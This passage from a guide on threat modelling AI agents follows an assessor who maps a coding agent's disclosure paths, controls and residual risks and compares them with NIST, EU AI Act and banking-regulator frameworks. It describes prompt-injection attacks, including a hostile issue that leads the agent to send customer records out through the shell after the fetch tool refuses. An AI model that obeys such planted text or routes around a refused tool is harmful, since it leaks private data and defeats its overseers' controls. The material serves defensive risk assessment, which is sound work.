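Daniel may also have missed a threat, since *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) cites a study that found STRIDE prone to missing them. It also cites research in which written descriptions of a system were sometimes more useful than diagrams for checking coverage. So Daniel goes through the leap-day story again and notices that the agent could put another dentist's records in its reply by mistake. A teaching exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a similar leak, where an agent adds one patient's data to another patient's referral. Daniel adds the accident to the disclosure threat for outgoing mail,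 since the harm is the same without an attacker.

### Counting the disclosure paths

A disclosure path joins one untrusted source, one sensitive asset and one outbound channel, the elements of the lethal trifecta. Priya's agent has three untrusted sources (mail, web pages and issue text), four sensitive assets (source code, customer records, the mailbox and the token) and two outbound channels (mail and web requests). It therefore has 24 disclosure paths (3 × 4 × 2).

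A close match to one of these paths has already occurred in a real product. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed that a single crafted issue in a public repository could get GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents on code repositories, to leak private code (SiliconANGLE's *'GitLost' vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026)). Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, so not every user was exposed. Four months before the disclosure, GitHub had explicitly assumed in *Under the hood* (2026) that agents would abuse legitimate channels. It had identified the threat correctly, but a particular setup could still allow it.

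GitHub's agent could publish what it read. If Priya's agent could post to the tracker, it would have a third outbound channel and 12 more paths.

Daniel's first idea is to restrict the fetch tool to a few documentation sites. This doesn't close the web channel, because the shell still has network access:

1. A hostile issue tells the agent to send the customer records to an outside site.
2. The fetch tool refuses, because the site isn't on its list.
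3. The model asks the shell to run an ordinary program for web requests.
4. The program sends the records.

All 24 combinations of source, asset and channel are still possible. Anthropic gives the same warning about Claude Code, where restricting the fetch tool doesn't prevent network access if the agent can use the shell. Restricting the sandbox alone isn't enough either, because its list of allowed sites doesn't limit the fetch tool. GitHub's *Security Architecture* avoids the problem by sending traffic from both the shell and the fetch tool through one firewall.

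Following a published threat model can lead an assessor to make this mistake. In OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration*, the entry for data theft through web requests identifies only the fetch tool as affected and recommends a list of allowed addresses. OpenClaw covers shell commands elsewhere, but an assessor who worked through the entries one at a time might consider the web channel closed too early.

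Daniel therefore turns off the shell's network access as well. He leaves out any site where a stranger could open an account and collect uploaded data.

The token needs similar care because Claude Code's rules against reading a file don't stop a script from opening it, and the sandbox's read restrictions don't apply to the agent's own file tool. Daniel avoids both problems by moving the token to the company's build server, which publishes code after a colleague has reviewed it. GitHub likewise keeps credentials in separate containers that its agents can't read.

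| Controls | Sources | Assets | Channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Fetch tool restricted | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Fetch tool and shell both restricted | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Token also out of reach | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Going from 24 paths to 9 removes 62.5% of them, but the risk could fall by much more or much less. The paths aren't equally likely or equally harmful, and they aren't independent, since they all require the model to obey hostile text. The total also depends on how Daniel divides up the assets. If he listed patients' names and appointments separately, the total would rise without any change to the agent. The count is useful mainly for comparing designs with the same lists, and for showing when a control hasn't closed any paths.

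The nine remaining paths all use outgoing mail, as long as the web channel stays closed. A planted script could reopen that channel if Priya later ran it outside the sandbox, so she has to run the project's code inside the sandbox too and turn off her editor's automatic tasks.

### Two boundary records

Daniel writes a record for every flow. These are the ones for shell commands and outgoing mail, with the controls in place.

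| Field | Shell command | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides | The agent and the laptop's operating system | The agent and people outside the company |
| Direction | Outward (output has its own record) | Outward |
| What crosses | Any command text | Recipient, subject and plain text, without attachments |
| Who can write it | The model, and through it anyone who sends mail, files an issue or edits an allowed page | The same people |
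| Authority used | Priya's account, limited by the sandbox | A mail key on a company server, then Priya's own account when she presses "send" |
| Assets reachable | Source code and customer records | Source code, customer records and the mailbox |
| Controls, and what enforces them | The sandbox blocks the network, the rest of the home directory and writing outside the project folder. Nothing stops a command from damaging the project folder. | A gateway program on the server can save drafts but can't send them, and accepts 20 a day. Nothing stops Priya from sending a bad draft. |
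| Evidence that they work | On 3 December, a tester tried to contact a website, read a dummy file in the home directory and write outside the project folder. All three attempts failed with the sandbox on and worked with it off. | On 3 December, the gateway refused a tester's request to send a message, and also refused a 21st draft. Priya's review is untested. |
| What the company logs | Commands, results and refusals | Drafts, Priya's edits and sent messages |
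| Owner | Daniel | Priya's manager |
| Date | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Review trigger | A new tool, model or sandbox version, or any command allowed outside the sandbox | A request to send without review, a higher daily limit, or a draft with the wrong customer's data |

The shell record mentions commands run outside the sandbox because a product may allow exceptions. For example, when a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. If a permission rule already allows that command, the retry can run without a prompt. A setting turns these retries off, and Daniel would check it before relying on the sandbox.

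The limit of 20 drafts is there to protect Priya's attention. GitHub also limits how many changes an agent can make in one run. Its software holds the changes until the run ends, then checks and filters them.

### The top three risks

Daniel combines his ratings with NIST's example tables.

| Risk | Controls | Attempt | Harm follows | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the token | Before | High | High | High | Very high | Very high |
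| | After | High | Very low | Low | Very high | Moderate |
| Customer records or mail reach an outsider | Before | High | High | High | High | High |
| | After | High | Moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| A planted script runs outside the sandbox | Before | Moderate | High | Moderate | Very high | High |
| | After | Moderate | Low | Low | High | Low |

The remaining danger to the token is that someone reaches the build server through a route Daniel missed. He keeps the impact at very high because a thief could still alter every dentist's software. In NIST's table, a low likelihood and a very high impact give a moderate risk.

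The rating for leaked records depends on Priya's review of each reply. She sends about ten a day and can see the recipient and the full text, which should make them easier to judge than a stream of permission prompts. Daniel still won't rate the chance of harm as low, because so few testers in Anthropic's approval study caught the dangerous command. Microsoft also lists time pressure on approvers as a residual risk of its toolkit.

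The impact of a planted script falls from very high to high because the script could no longer find the token but could still steal customer records.

Someone else might choose different ratings, but with a fixed table, the same ratings at least produce the same result. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* sometimes assigns different risk levels to the same ratings. It rates two threats as medium likelihood and critical impact, but labels one a critical risk and the other a high risk. It rates two others as high likelihood and medium impact, but labels one a high risk and the other a medium risk. There may be good reasons for these differences, but the matrix doesn't include them.

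### Deploy, restrict or refuse?

Daniel recommends refusing the agent as Priya first described it. A stranger could possibly get the token by filing an issue, and no benefit to one engineer justifies that risk.

He recommends a restricted version for three months. The agent can draft mail but not send it, the shell has no network access, the fetch tool reaches only the approved sites, and the token stays on the build server. During that time, the company has to replace the real customer records in the project folder with made-up ones. This would reduce the paths to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 and prevent some accidental leaks, but Priya would have to send each reply and install software packages herself.

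Three residual risks need someone's acceptance:

- Priya may send a draft that contains private data. The company reconsiders if she sends one, or misses a test draft that Daniel plants.
- The sandbox or an approved site may have a flaw that lets data out. The company reconsiders when a relevant flaw becomes public.
- The agent may damage the project folder. The company reconsiders if it can't restore lost work from the daily backup.

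Priya shouldn't accept these risks, because most of the harm would fall on dentists and their patients. Daniel shouldn't either, since he would be approving his own assessment. The managing director is responsible for both the product and the customers' data, so she decides whether to accept the risks. Her signature covers this version for three months, or until a review trigger occurs, if that is sooner.

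### Comparison with Apache Magpie

Apache Magpie is an open-source framework that resembles Priya's agent. It helps software maintainers with jobs such as handling security reports. They run it on their own computers, where it reads mail, issues and web pages and runs shell commands. A member of the project's management committee reviewed its threat model in November 2026.

| | Priya's agent | Apache Magpie |
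|---|---|---|
| Structure | 11 flows | 9 trust boundaries, 12 classes of input |
| STRIDE threats | 12 | 33 for its security skills, plus 4 that involve several skills |
| Mail | Drafts only | Drafts only |
| Network for commands | Off | Approved sites only |
| Priorities | Likelihood and impact | Severity alone |
| Accepted risks | 3 | 11, each with a trigger for reconsidering it |

The two assessments reach similar conclusions about controls. Magpie's threat model treats rules that block particular shell commands as advisory and the list of approved sites as the real control, but acknowledges that data can still leave through an approved site. Like Daniel, it puts stolen credentials in the top group. Ranking by severity alone avoids guessing how often people will attack, but makes it harder to choose between two equally severe problems.

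Magpie relies more on human approval. Its threat model assumes that a competent maintainer reads every proposed change and serves as the final defence. A maintainer who approves everything would turn Magpie into an autonomous agent, which is outside the threat model's scope. It is good that this assumption is explicit. But given the approval study, careless approval is one of the more likely failures, so Daniel is right to score it.

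Magpie's developers also tested the draft model against the project's history by checking how it would classify about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts. Three of the draft's claims would have led them to dismiss problems that the project had fixed, so they narrowed those claims. Priya's agent is new and has no history to test against.

The comparison also shows two mistakes in Daniel's work. Magpie includes a boundary for software from outside, but Daniel's assessment doesn't. Priya installs packages outside the sandbox, so a malicious package could run with her permissions. Counting packages as a fourth untrusted source would raise the original number of paths from 24 to 32 and the final number from 9 to 12. Daniel adds a condition that she may install only versions the company has reviewed.

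Daniel's other mistake is dismissing the cell for elevation of privilege through file reads. He reasoned that any outside text would have arrived through a source already on his list. But once the agent copies an issue into the project folder, nothing marks it as outside text. In one of Magpie's threats, the agent saves hostile text on day 0 and reads it again on day 7 during a different job. Daniel restores the cell, bringing the total to 13, and has the agent save outside text only in a separate folder that its software labels as untrusted. The managing director gets the corrected version to sign.

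## What do the NIST AI RMF and other official frameworks ask for?

Suppose the company's largest customer, a chain of dental clinics, sends a questionnaire before the managing director signs. One question is whether the company follows the NIST AI RMF. Daniel wrote his asset list, diagram, boundary records and ranked risks without the framework in mind. Much of his work fits it anyway, but comparing the two shows that he left out a few things.

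### The four functions

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations in any sector that build, deploy or use AI systems. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions.

| Function | What the organisation does | At Daniel's company |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and the amount of risk it will tolerate | The managing director decides whether to accept the residual risks |
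| Map | Works out what the system is for, what it consists of and whom it could affect | Daniel interviews Priya, lists the assets and draws the flows |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | A tester tries to get past the sandbox |
| Manage | Decides how to treat each risk and prepares for incidents | Priya gets a restricted version for three months |

The functions break down into 72 numbered outcomes, 18 of them under Map. An outcome describes a result, such as having a way to keep an inventory of AI systems, and leaves the method to the organisation. NIST doesn't intend the list as a checklist or a fixed sequence, and an organisation can select only some of the outcomes. NIST does expect most organisations to start with Map once they have Govern in place.

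The customer's question is therefore hard to answer with yes or no. A company can say it uses the framework whether it has adopted three outcomes or all 72. Daniel would do better to list the outcomes he has covered, with the evidence for each. If he gets stuck on one, he can consult the companion Playbook, which suggests actions for every outcome. NIST describes these suggestions as voluntary too.

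### Where each part of the map fits

| Part of the assessment | Outcome | What the outcome covers | Daniel's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Govern 1.6 | A way to keep track of the organisation's AI systems | One entry, for Priya's agent |
| Users and setting | Map 1.1 | Purpose, users, relevant laws and place of use | The interview with Priya |
| Human oversight | Map 3.5 | Oversight that someone has defined, assessed and documented | Priya's review of each draft |
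| Components | Map 4.1 | A method for mapping the technical and legal risks of components | The diagram and the STRIDE table |
| Controls | Map 4.2 | Documented controls for each component, including other companies' AI | The boundary records |
| Impacts | Map 5.1 | The likelihood and size of each impact | The ranked risks |
| Monitoring | Measure 2.4 | Watching the system and its components in use | The log on the company's server |
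| Security testing | Measure 2.7 | Evaluating and documenting security and resilience | The tests of 3 December |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Govern 1.6 concerns the mechanism for keeping an inventory, and a single entry is not a mechanism. Daniel knows about Priya's agent only because she asked for it. To find agents that colleagues have already installed, the company would need to search its configuration files, permission grants and network logs routinely.

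Map 1.1 includes the types of users and what they expect from the system. An assessor who reads this literally will list only Priya, because a stranger who files a hostile issue isn't a user. The stranger isn't one of the framework's "AI actors" either, because those are people with an active role in the system's life cycle, such as building or operating it. But Map 1.1 also covers assumptions about risk, so Daniel can record there that almost anyone can submit text that this agent will read.

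Map 3.5 asks for human oversight to be assessed as well as defined and documented. Daniel has defined and documented Priya's review, but his record for outgoing mail describes it as untested. He can claim this outcome in full only after he has planted a few bad drafts and seen how many she catches.

Map 4 would have prevented one of Daniel's mistakes. It covers all components of the system, including third-party software and data, so he would have had to ask about the packages that Priya installs. He noticed them only when he compared his work with Apache Magpie's.

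Under Map 5.1, an organisation can base its estimates on public incident reports and past uses of similar systems, among other sources. The leak from GitHub's workflows is that kind of evidence for Priya's agent. NIST prescribes no scale here, so Daniel can keep the ratings he took from SP 800-30. But Map 5.1 also covers beneficial impacts, and he hasn't written down what the company gains from the agent. Without an estimate of the time it saves Priya, the managing director can't judge whether the remaining risks are worth taking.

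Monitoring and testing both depend on the components that the organisation identified under Map. Measure 2.4 concerns those components, so nobody is likely to monitor one missing from the diagram. Someone also has to check the refusals recorded in the company's log. Otherwise, the log will help to reconstruct an incident but won't reveal one in progress.

NIST adds in Measure 1.3 that regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. The tester who tried to send mail through the gateway meets this condition, as long as they didn't write the gateway.

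### No outcome requires a trust boundary

The term "trust boundary" doesn't appear in the Map table or anywhere else in the Core. NIST doesn't require a boundary map, so a company could cover every Map outcome without drawing one.

The word "security" doesn't appear in Map's 18 outcomes either. Yet under Measure 2.7, an organisation evaluates security and resilience "as identified in the map function". An organisation using the Core therefore needs its own way to identify security risks before it tests for them. A boundary map is a good way to do this for an agent.

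Suppose a colleague of Daniel's had instead made a list of components, with the supplier, known risks and controls for the model, the mail tool, the fetch tool and the shell. This would be a reasonable answer to Map 4.1 and 4.2. It would record a list of approved sites for the fetch tool and a sandbox for the shell, and both entries would look fine. But it would not show that the shell could reach the sites that the fetch tool refuses, or that text from the issue tracker could steer the mail tool. A boundary map shows such paths, which would be just as good a reason to draw one if the framework didn't exist.

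NIST also has a good reason to be vague, because its framework has to suit any AI system, including a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. That model has no tools, and unfair predictions may be a bigger problem than hostile input, so requiring a map of trust boundaries would add paperwork and reveal few risks. NIST's definition of an AI system mentions varying levels of autonomy, so it covers agents, but its examples of outputs are "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and anyone assessing an agent has to add the agent's actions.

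A boundary map also doesn't cover most of the framework. The eight outcomes in the table are about a ninth of the total, and others concern fairness, environmental impact, the views of affected communities and ways for people to report problems. For example, Priya's agent might draft worse replies to dentists who write in poor English. This involves no untrusted content or stolen credential, so Daniel could study his 11 flows without noticing it. He would have to compare the drafts.

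### From the map to a decision

NIST expects an organisation that has finished Map to know enough for an initial go/no-go decision on designing, developing or deploying the system. Daniel made such a decision when he refused the original design. He based it on the interview and the diagram, without attacking the model, so the company avoided testing a design it would never use.

A "go" at this stage is provisional. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation considers the results of Map and Measure, then decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. If the restricted agent passed every security test but Priya had to redo its replies, the company should still drop it.

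In the rest of Manage, the organization uses the map to decide what to do about each risk. Manage 1.2 calls for ranking risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available, which is close to what Daniel did. Manage 1.3 lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. Daniel avoided one risk by moving the token off the laptop, mitigated several with the sandbox and the mail gateway, and proposed that the managing director accept three. He transferred none. Insurance might pay for some of the damage from a leak of customer records, but it wouldn't restore their privacy.

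Under Manage 1.4, the organisation documents the residual risks, meaning those that remain, to inform its end users and anyone downstream who acquires the system. Priya is the end user, so she should see the list that the managing director signs, including the entry about her own drafts. If the company later sold the agent to dental practices, their managers would need such a list too.

The comparison with Manage shows two omissions. First, Daniel never considered an alternative without AI, a step included in Manage 2.1. An ordinary script could match the error message in a bug report against the tracker and offer Priya a standard reply. It would do only a small part of the agent's job, but no email could make it do anything else. Daniel should at least note why the company wants more than that.

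Daniel's records also leave out how to switch the agent off. Manage 2.4 covers mechanisms for deactivating a system that behaves differently from its intended use, and who is responsible for doing so. The records list an owner for each boundary and the events that trigger a review, but not who can revoke the mail key at night or how long that takes. Daniel adds a name, a deputy and a short procedure. The same procedure will be useful if the company decides not to continue after three months, because the key would still work after the agent is gone unless someone revoked it.

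### "AI" and "SI" in US documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which US agencies write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, though the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. An "SI agent" in a recent federal document is an ordinary AI agent like Priya's, and the term doesn't imply that it is smarter than people.

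The order applies to websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that it doesn't itself change the legal definition of AI, and that nobody has to rewrite existing contracts or regulations. Organisations will therefore see both terms used for the same systems. An assessor needn't rename anything in the inventory but should search for both terms, since NIST has renamed some projects halfway through and left their earlier publications unchanged. CAISI, the NIST centre behind the hijacking tests, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

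### What NIST is still working on

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the AI RMF and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), one reason is that the White House's AI Action Plan directed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

These changes would probably have little effect on a boundary map, because none of the eight outcomes in Daniel's table mentions any of the subjects on that list. Diversity, for instance, appears in Govern 3 and Map 1.2, which are not in the table. NIST may well revise other parts too, and it could renumber the outcomes. Daniel should therefore write "AI RMF 1.0" next to each number he cites, so that later readers can find the right text.

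NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or sector. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

NIST's control overlays should give more specific help for agents. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, including the one on internal connections that resembles a boundary record. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned overlays. One is for single agents, such as Priya's, and another is for systems of several agents, such as the shoe shop's refund chain. The other three are for assistants based on language models, predictive AI and developers.

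NIST hasn't released either of the agent overlays yet. In May, a NIST manager expected a draft on agents between late summer and early autumn and final versions of the guidance by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). When NIST last updated the project page, on 20 October, the only overlay text on it was an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. A company deploying an agent now shouldn't wait for the overlays.

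An organisation can take controls directly from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which has entries for least privilege (AC-6), rules on where information may flow (AC-4) and protecting a system's boundaries (SC-7). Federal agencies have to apply the catalogue to their own systems, while private companies can choose whether to use it. These controls suit keys, accounts and network connections, but the assessor still has to work out who can write the content of each information flow.

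The Cyber AI Profile is further along. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cybersecurity risk, to AI. The first draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, was open for comment until 30 January 2026. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems themselves ("Secure"), using AI to defend against attacks ("Defend"), and countering attacks that people carry out with AI ("Thwart"). The first matters most to Daniel.

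NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May, and the manager hoped to publish the next version in the summer. In November, the renamed project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". Daniel can borrow ideas from the draft, such as its detailed inventory, but he shouldn't tell a customer that his company meets a finished standard.

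In early 2026, NIST also asked the public for information about the security of agents. The OpenID Foundation's March warning about coarse access controls reflects its focus on identity, but the shoe shop's trouble with Maria's credentials suggests the warning is right. NIST's identity project deals with part of this problem. The overlay for several agents would be a sensible place to cover how to keep permissions from growing as one agent passes a job to the next.

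### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is law, and companies that sell AI systems in the EU may have to follow it wherever they are based. The duties most relevant to a boundary map apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and certain decisions in education. An agent that helps one engineer with bug reports or answers a shoe shop's email is almost certainly not high-risk.

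Suppose, though, that Priya's company builds an agent that reads applications for jobs at dental practices and suggests whom to interview. Recruitment is on the Act's list, so the company, as the system's provider, would have several duties.

| Article | The provider's duty | What a boundary map would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Run a risk management process throughout the system's life | Threats, controls and residual risks |
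| 11 | Write technical documentation before selling the system, and keep it current | The diagram, and what crosses each boundary |
| 12 | Make the system record events automatically | A list of the flows worth logging |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | The points where a person can stop an action |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Attack paths and test results |

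The documentation duty comes closest to requiring a boundary map. Annex IV of the Act asks for a description of how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. It also covers the cybersecurity measures and the system's architecture, including how the software components feed into each other. The annex doesn't use the term "trust boundary", but a numbered diagram with a register would supply much of what the authorities want to see.

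Article 15 covers outsiders who try to change a system's behaviour or output by exploiting its weaknesses. It names attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a job application with hidden instructions fits the second description well. The company would have to address that attack where appropriate, and to do so it would need to know that every applicant can write to the model's context.

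A boundary map made for the company's own purposes would still need changes, because Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hostile application that makes the agent disclose other applicants' details falls under Article 9, since the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, but one that only loses the company money by using up its allowance for model calls does not. Daniel would have to rank his assets again by how their loss would affect applicants.

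Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A design in which a recruiter approves a hundred rankings in a row might not meet this requirement, since few testers in Anthropic's approval study rejected a dangerous command.

The dental practices that use the agent would have lighter duties as its deployers. They would have to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But a deployer can become a provider by giving a system a new purpose. If a practice used a general office agent that wasn't high-risk to shortlist applicants, the practice could take on the provider's duties. This can happen easily with agents because a new purpose may need only a new sentence in the instructions, so a review trigger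 for "a new kind of job" would be worth adding to the boundary records.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

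The recruitment agent's developers have about a year, and some of the work is much easier to do early. For example, they can't recover events that the software didn't log, whereas they could still redraw a diagram in an afternoon in November 2027.

### What bank examiners look for

The other official documents leave more to the reader's judgement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On 4 November 2026, it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will still read it closely, because it contains the questions an examiner may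 ask.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests classifying risk by those consequences, by how much agency the bank hands over and by the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

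This agrees with treating the power to act as an asset. In the shoe shop, the payment agent may be the simplest of the three, so an assessor who ranked the agents by the quality of their models might look at it last, even though its account can refund up to $5,000.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may document before it deploys an agent and after any material change. Most of these items have a counterpart in a boundary map.

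| What the bank may document | Where a boundary map has it |
|---|---|
| What the agent is and isn't designed to do | Nowhere, unless the assessor adds a statement of purpose |
| Who or what may invoke it | The field for authority |
| The data and systems it may access | The field for reachable assets |
| The actions it could take | The outward flows |
| When a person should review or suspend it | The controls and review triggers |

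The first row is a gap in Daniel's method. His records describe what the agent can reach, but he didn't record its purpose, which he learned in the interview. A later reader couldn't tell whether an agent that had started answering billing questions was still doing its job.

A bank that documented only the items in this table could overlook people who can write text that the agent reads. "Who or what may invoke it" covers the employee who gives an agent a task and perhaps another program that calls it. It doesn't cover a customer who writes a hostile message in the reference field of a payment, even though that text may reach the model. The summary does mention that examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, which gives a bank a reason to investigate, but the bank would have to add the field for "who can write it" itself.

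The framework also covers outside agents that reach a bank through its channels, such as a customer's agent that logs in to move money. A diagram of the bank's trust boundaries should include these agents, even though an inventory of the bank's own agents won't.

The OCC doesn't want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A leak through an agent belongs with the bank's other operational and compliance risks, which people are already responsible for managing. This is sensible as long as someone still reviews the whole path of a leak, since separate reviews could have missed EchoLeak.

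Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), gives similar advice in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends treating models, data, tools and agents as controlled technology assets. It warns that excessive permissions make unauthorised actions more likely, including multi-step attacks that extract data through a tool. An institution that lists what each agent can do and the paths by which data can leave it would have much of what it needs to check for these risks.

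### Singapore and the cybersecurity agencies

Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for agents in January 2026. The personal blog quintona picks out two features from it that matter for governance: the agent's action-space, meaning what it is allowed to do, and its autonomy, meaning how far it can decide when and how to act.

The distinction is useful because a boundary map records an agent's action-space but may leave out its autonomy. If the shoe shop's agent can refund up to $200, that limit is its action-space for payments and appears in the boundary record. Whether the agent pays by itself or waits for Maria's approval is a matter of autonomy, which the record shows only if somebody lists her approval as a control. An assessor using Singapore's framework could add a field that states whether the agent may use each power alone.

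National cybersecurity agencies also recommend threat modelling in their joint guidance. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises developers to model the threats to their system and to identify, track and protect its assets. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, is for organisations that run AI made by someone else. It recommends getting a threat model from the system's developer and protecting the boundaries between the AI system and the rest of the organisation's technology.

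Both documents are voluntary and cover AI systems in general, so they don't settle how to draw a boundary around an agent's memory or tools. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a newer set of practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, covers agents but deals mainly with incidents during training and evaluation.

Daniel can act at once on the advice to get a developer's threat model. He rents the model and the sandbox, and he doesn't know which attacks their makers considered out of scope. A company that adopted Apache Magpie, for instance, would need to know that Magpie's threat model excludes careless approval.

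Voluntary guidance can also become binding through a contract. If the dental chain makes the AI RMF a condition of its next order, the company will have to meet the contract's terms, even though NIST requires nothing. Daniel should ask for the contract to list the particular outcomes and the version, since NIST is now rewriting the framework. A promise to "comply with the NIST AI RMF" would leave the two companies to argue about 72 outcomes that NIST never meant as a checklist.

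## How complete are these maps, and how long do they stay accurate?

Daniel found two mistakes in his assessment of Priya's agent by comparing it with Apache Magpie's. Most assessors have nothing to compare theirs with, so they can't easily tell how much they have missed. Researchers can measure this in a classroom, where experts work out the right answers separately.

### How many threats do people miss?

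*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reports how well 57 master's students applied STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students worked in teams, mostly of four. They had lectures on the method, about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Each team drew a data flow diagram, checked its elements against a catalogue of threats and wrote up the threats that applied. Security experts marked the results.

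| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| System | No security controls | Login and access controls added |
| Reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In the first two years, the best team found 53 of 55 applicable threats but also reported 15 wrong ones, while the weakest found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more hours didn't reliably find more. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, and teams that rated the search as harder tended to do better. An assessor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a list is complete.

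Students new to STRIDE probably miss more threats than experienced assessors do. But their task was easier than assessing an agent, because all the teams' diagrams were correct, while an agent's diagram may leave out flows that nobody intended. The experts also counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalogue.

A second assessor would probably help. Scandariato and colleagues examined the two categories with the most missed threats and found no single threat that teams kept forgetting. If two teams each found 36% of the threats and their misses were independent, together they would find 1 − 0.64² = 59%. The gain would be smaller if some threats are hard for everyone to spot.

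The exercise also seems to have improved the students' security requirements. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams assumed the system would have some kind of login. Afterwards they specified details such as passwords that are hard to guess and sessions that expire. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the teams spending longer on the system.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeats a 2018 experiment by Tuma and Scandariato and describes the values from the 2015 study as similar.

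Language models can produce threat lists much faster than students can, but the speed is little help if the lists miss the same threats. ASTRIDE's evaluation doesn't report what share of threats its models missed.

Neither that evaluation nor the 2015 study tested whether systems with a threat model have fewer incidents. This would be hard to test for agents. Companies that map their agents are probably more careful in other ways too, which would make the maps look more effective than they are. They may also keep better logs and so notice more incidents, which would have the opposite effect.

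### What makes a map go out of date?

Even a complete map can become wrong without anyone at the company editing the agent.

| Event | Example | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| A tool appears or changes while the agent is running | The courier's server adds a tool that changes delivery addresses | The connection's record, which still describes a read-only tool |
| A permission changes | Priya's account gains the right to post in the issue tracker, and the agent uses her account | Outbound channels and everything that could leave through them |
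| The model changes | The provider retires the model and the company moves to its successor | Every test that relied on the model's behaviour |
| Memory gains a new source | The shoe shop's agent starts saving notes from a public chat window | Who can write to the notes, and which jobs retrieve them |
| An agent creates other agents | The email agent starts a helper for each complaint | The helpers' credentials, and what they can pass to each other |

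The change to Priya's account might look harmless to whoever approves it, because Priya is trustworthy. But it would double the agent's disclosure paths.

A model update is easy to overlook because the diagram stays the same. The update invalidates earlier tests of the model's resistance to prompt injection, but a test of the payment system's refund limit is still valid because that software will reject the same request as before. However, a more capable model may try requests that nobody tested, so the company should also look for new ways around the limit.

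A helper may start, use a key and disappear before anyone can list it. The shop can instead keep one record for each kind of helper, stating what those helpers may reach, how many may run and when they must stop. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends using single-use infrastructure where possible and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. Both measures help keep the record accurate because they give a helper fewer ways to leave something behind for the next one.

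Some events outside the system should also trigger a reassessment. A newly published attack may make a flow that looked safe dangerous, and an incident at another company may reveal a route the assessment missed. The company should also reassess after a near miss of its own.

### Scheduled reviews and automated discovery

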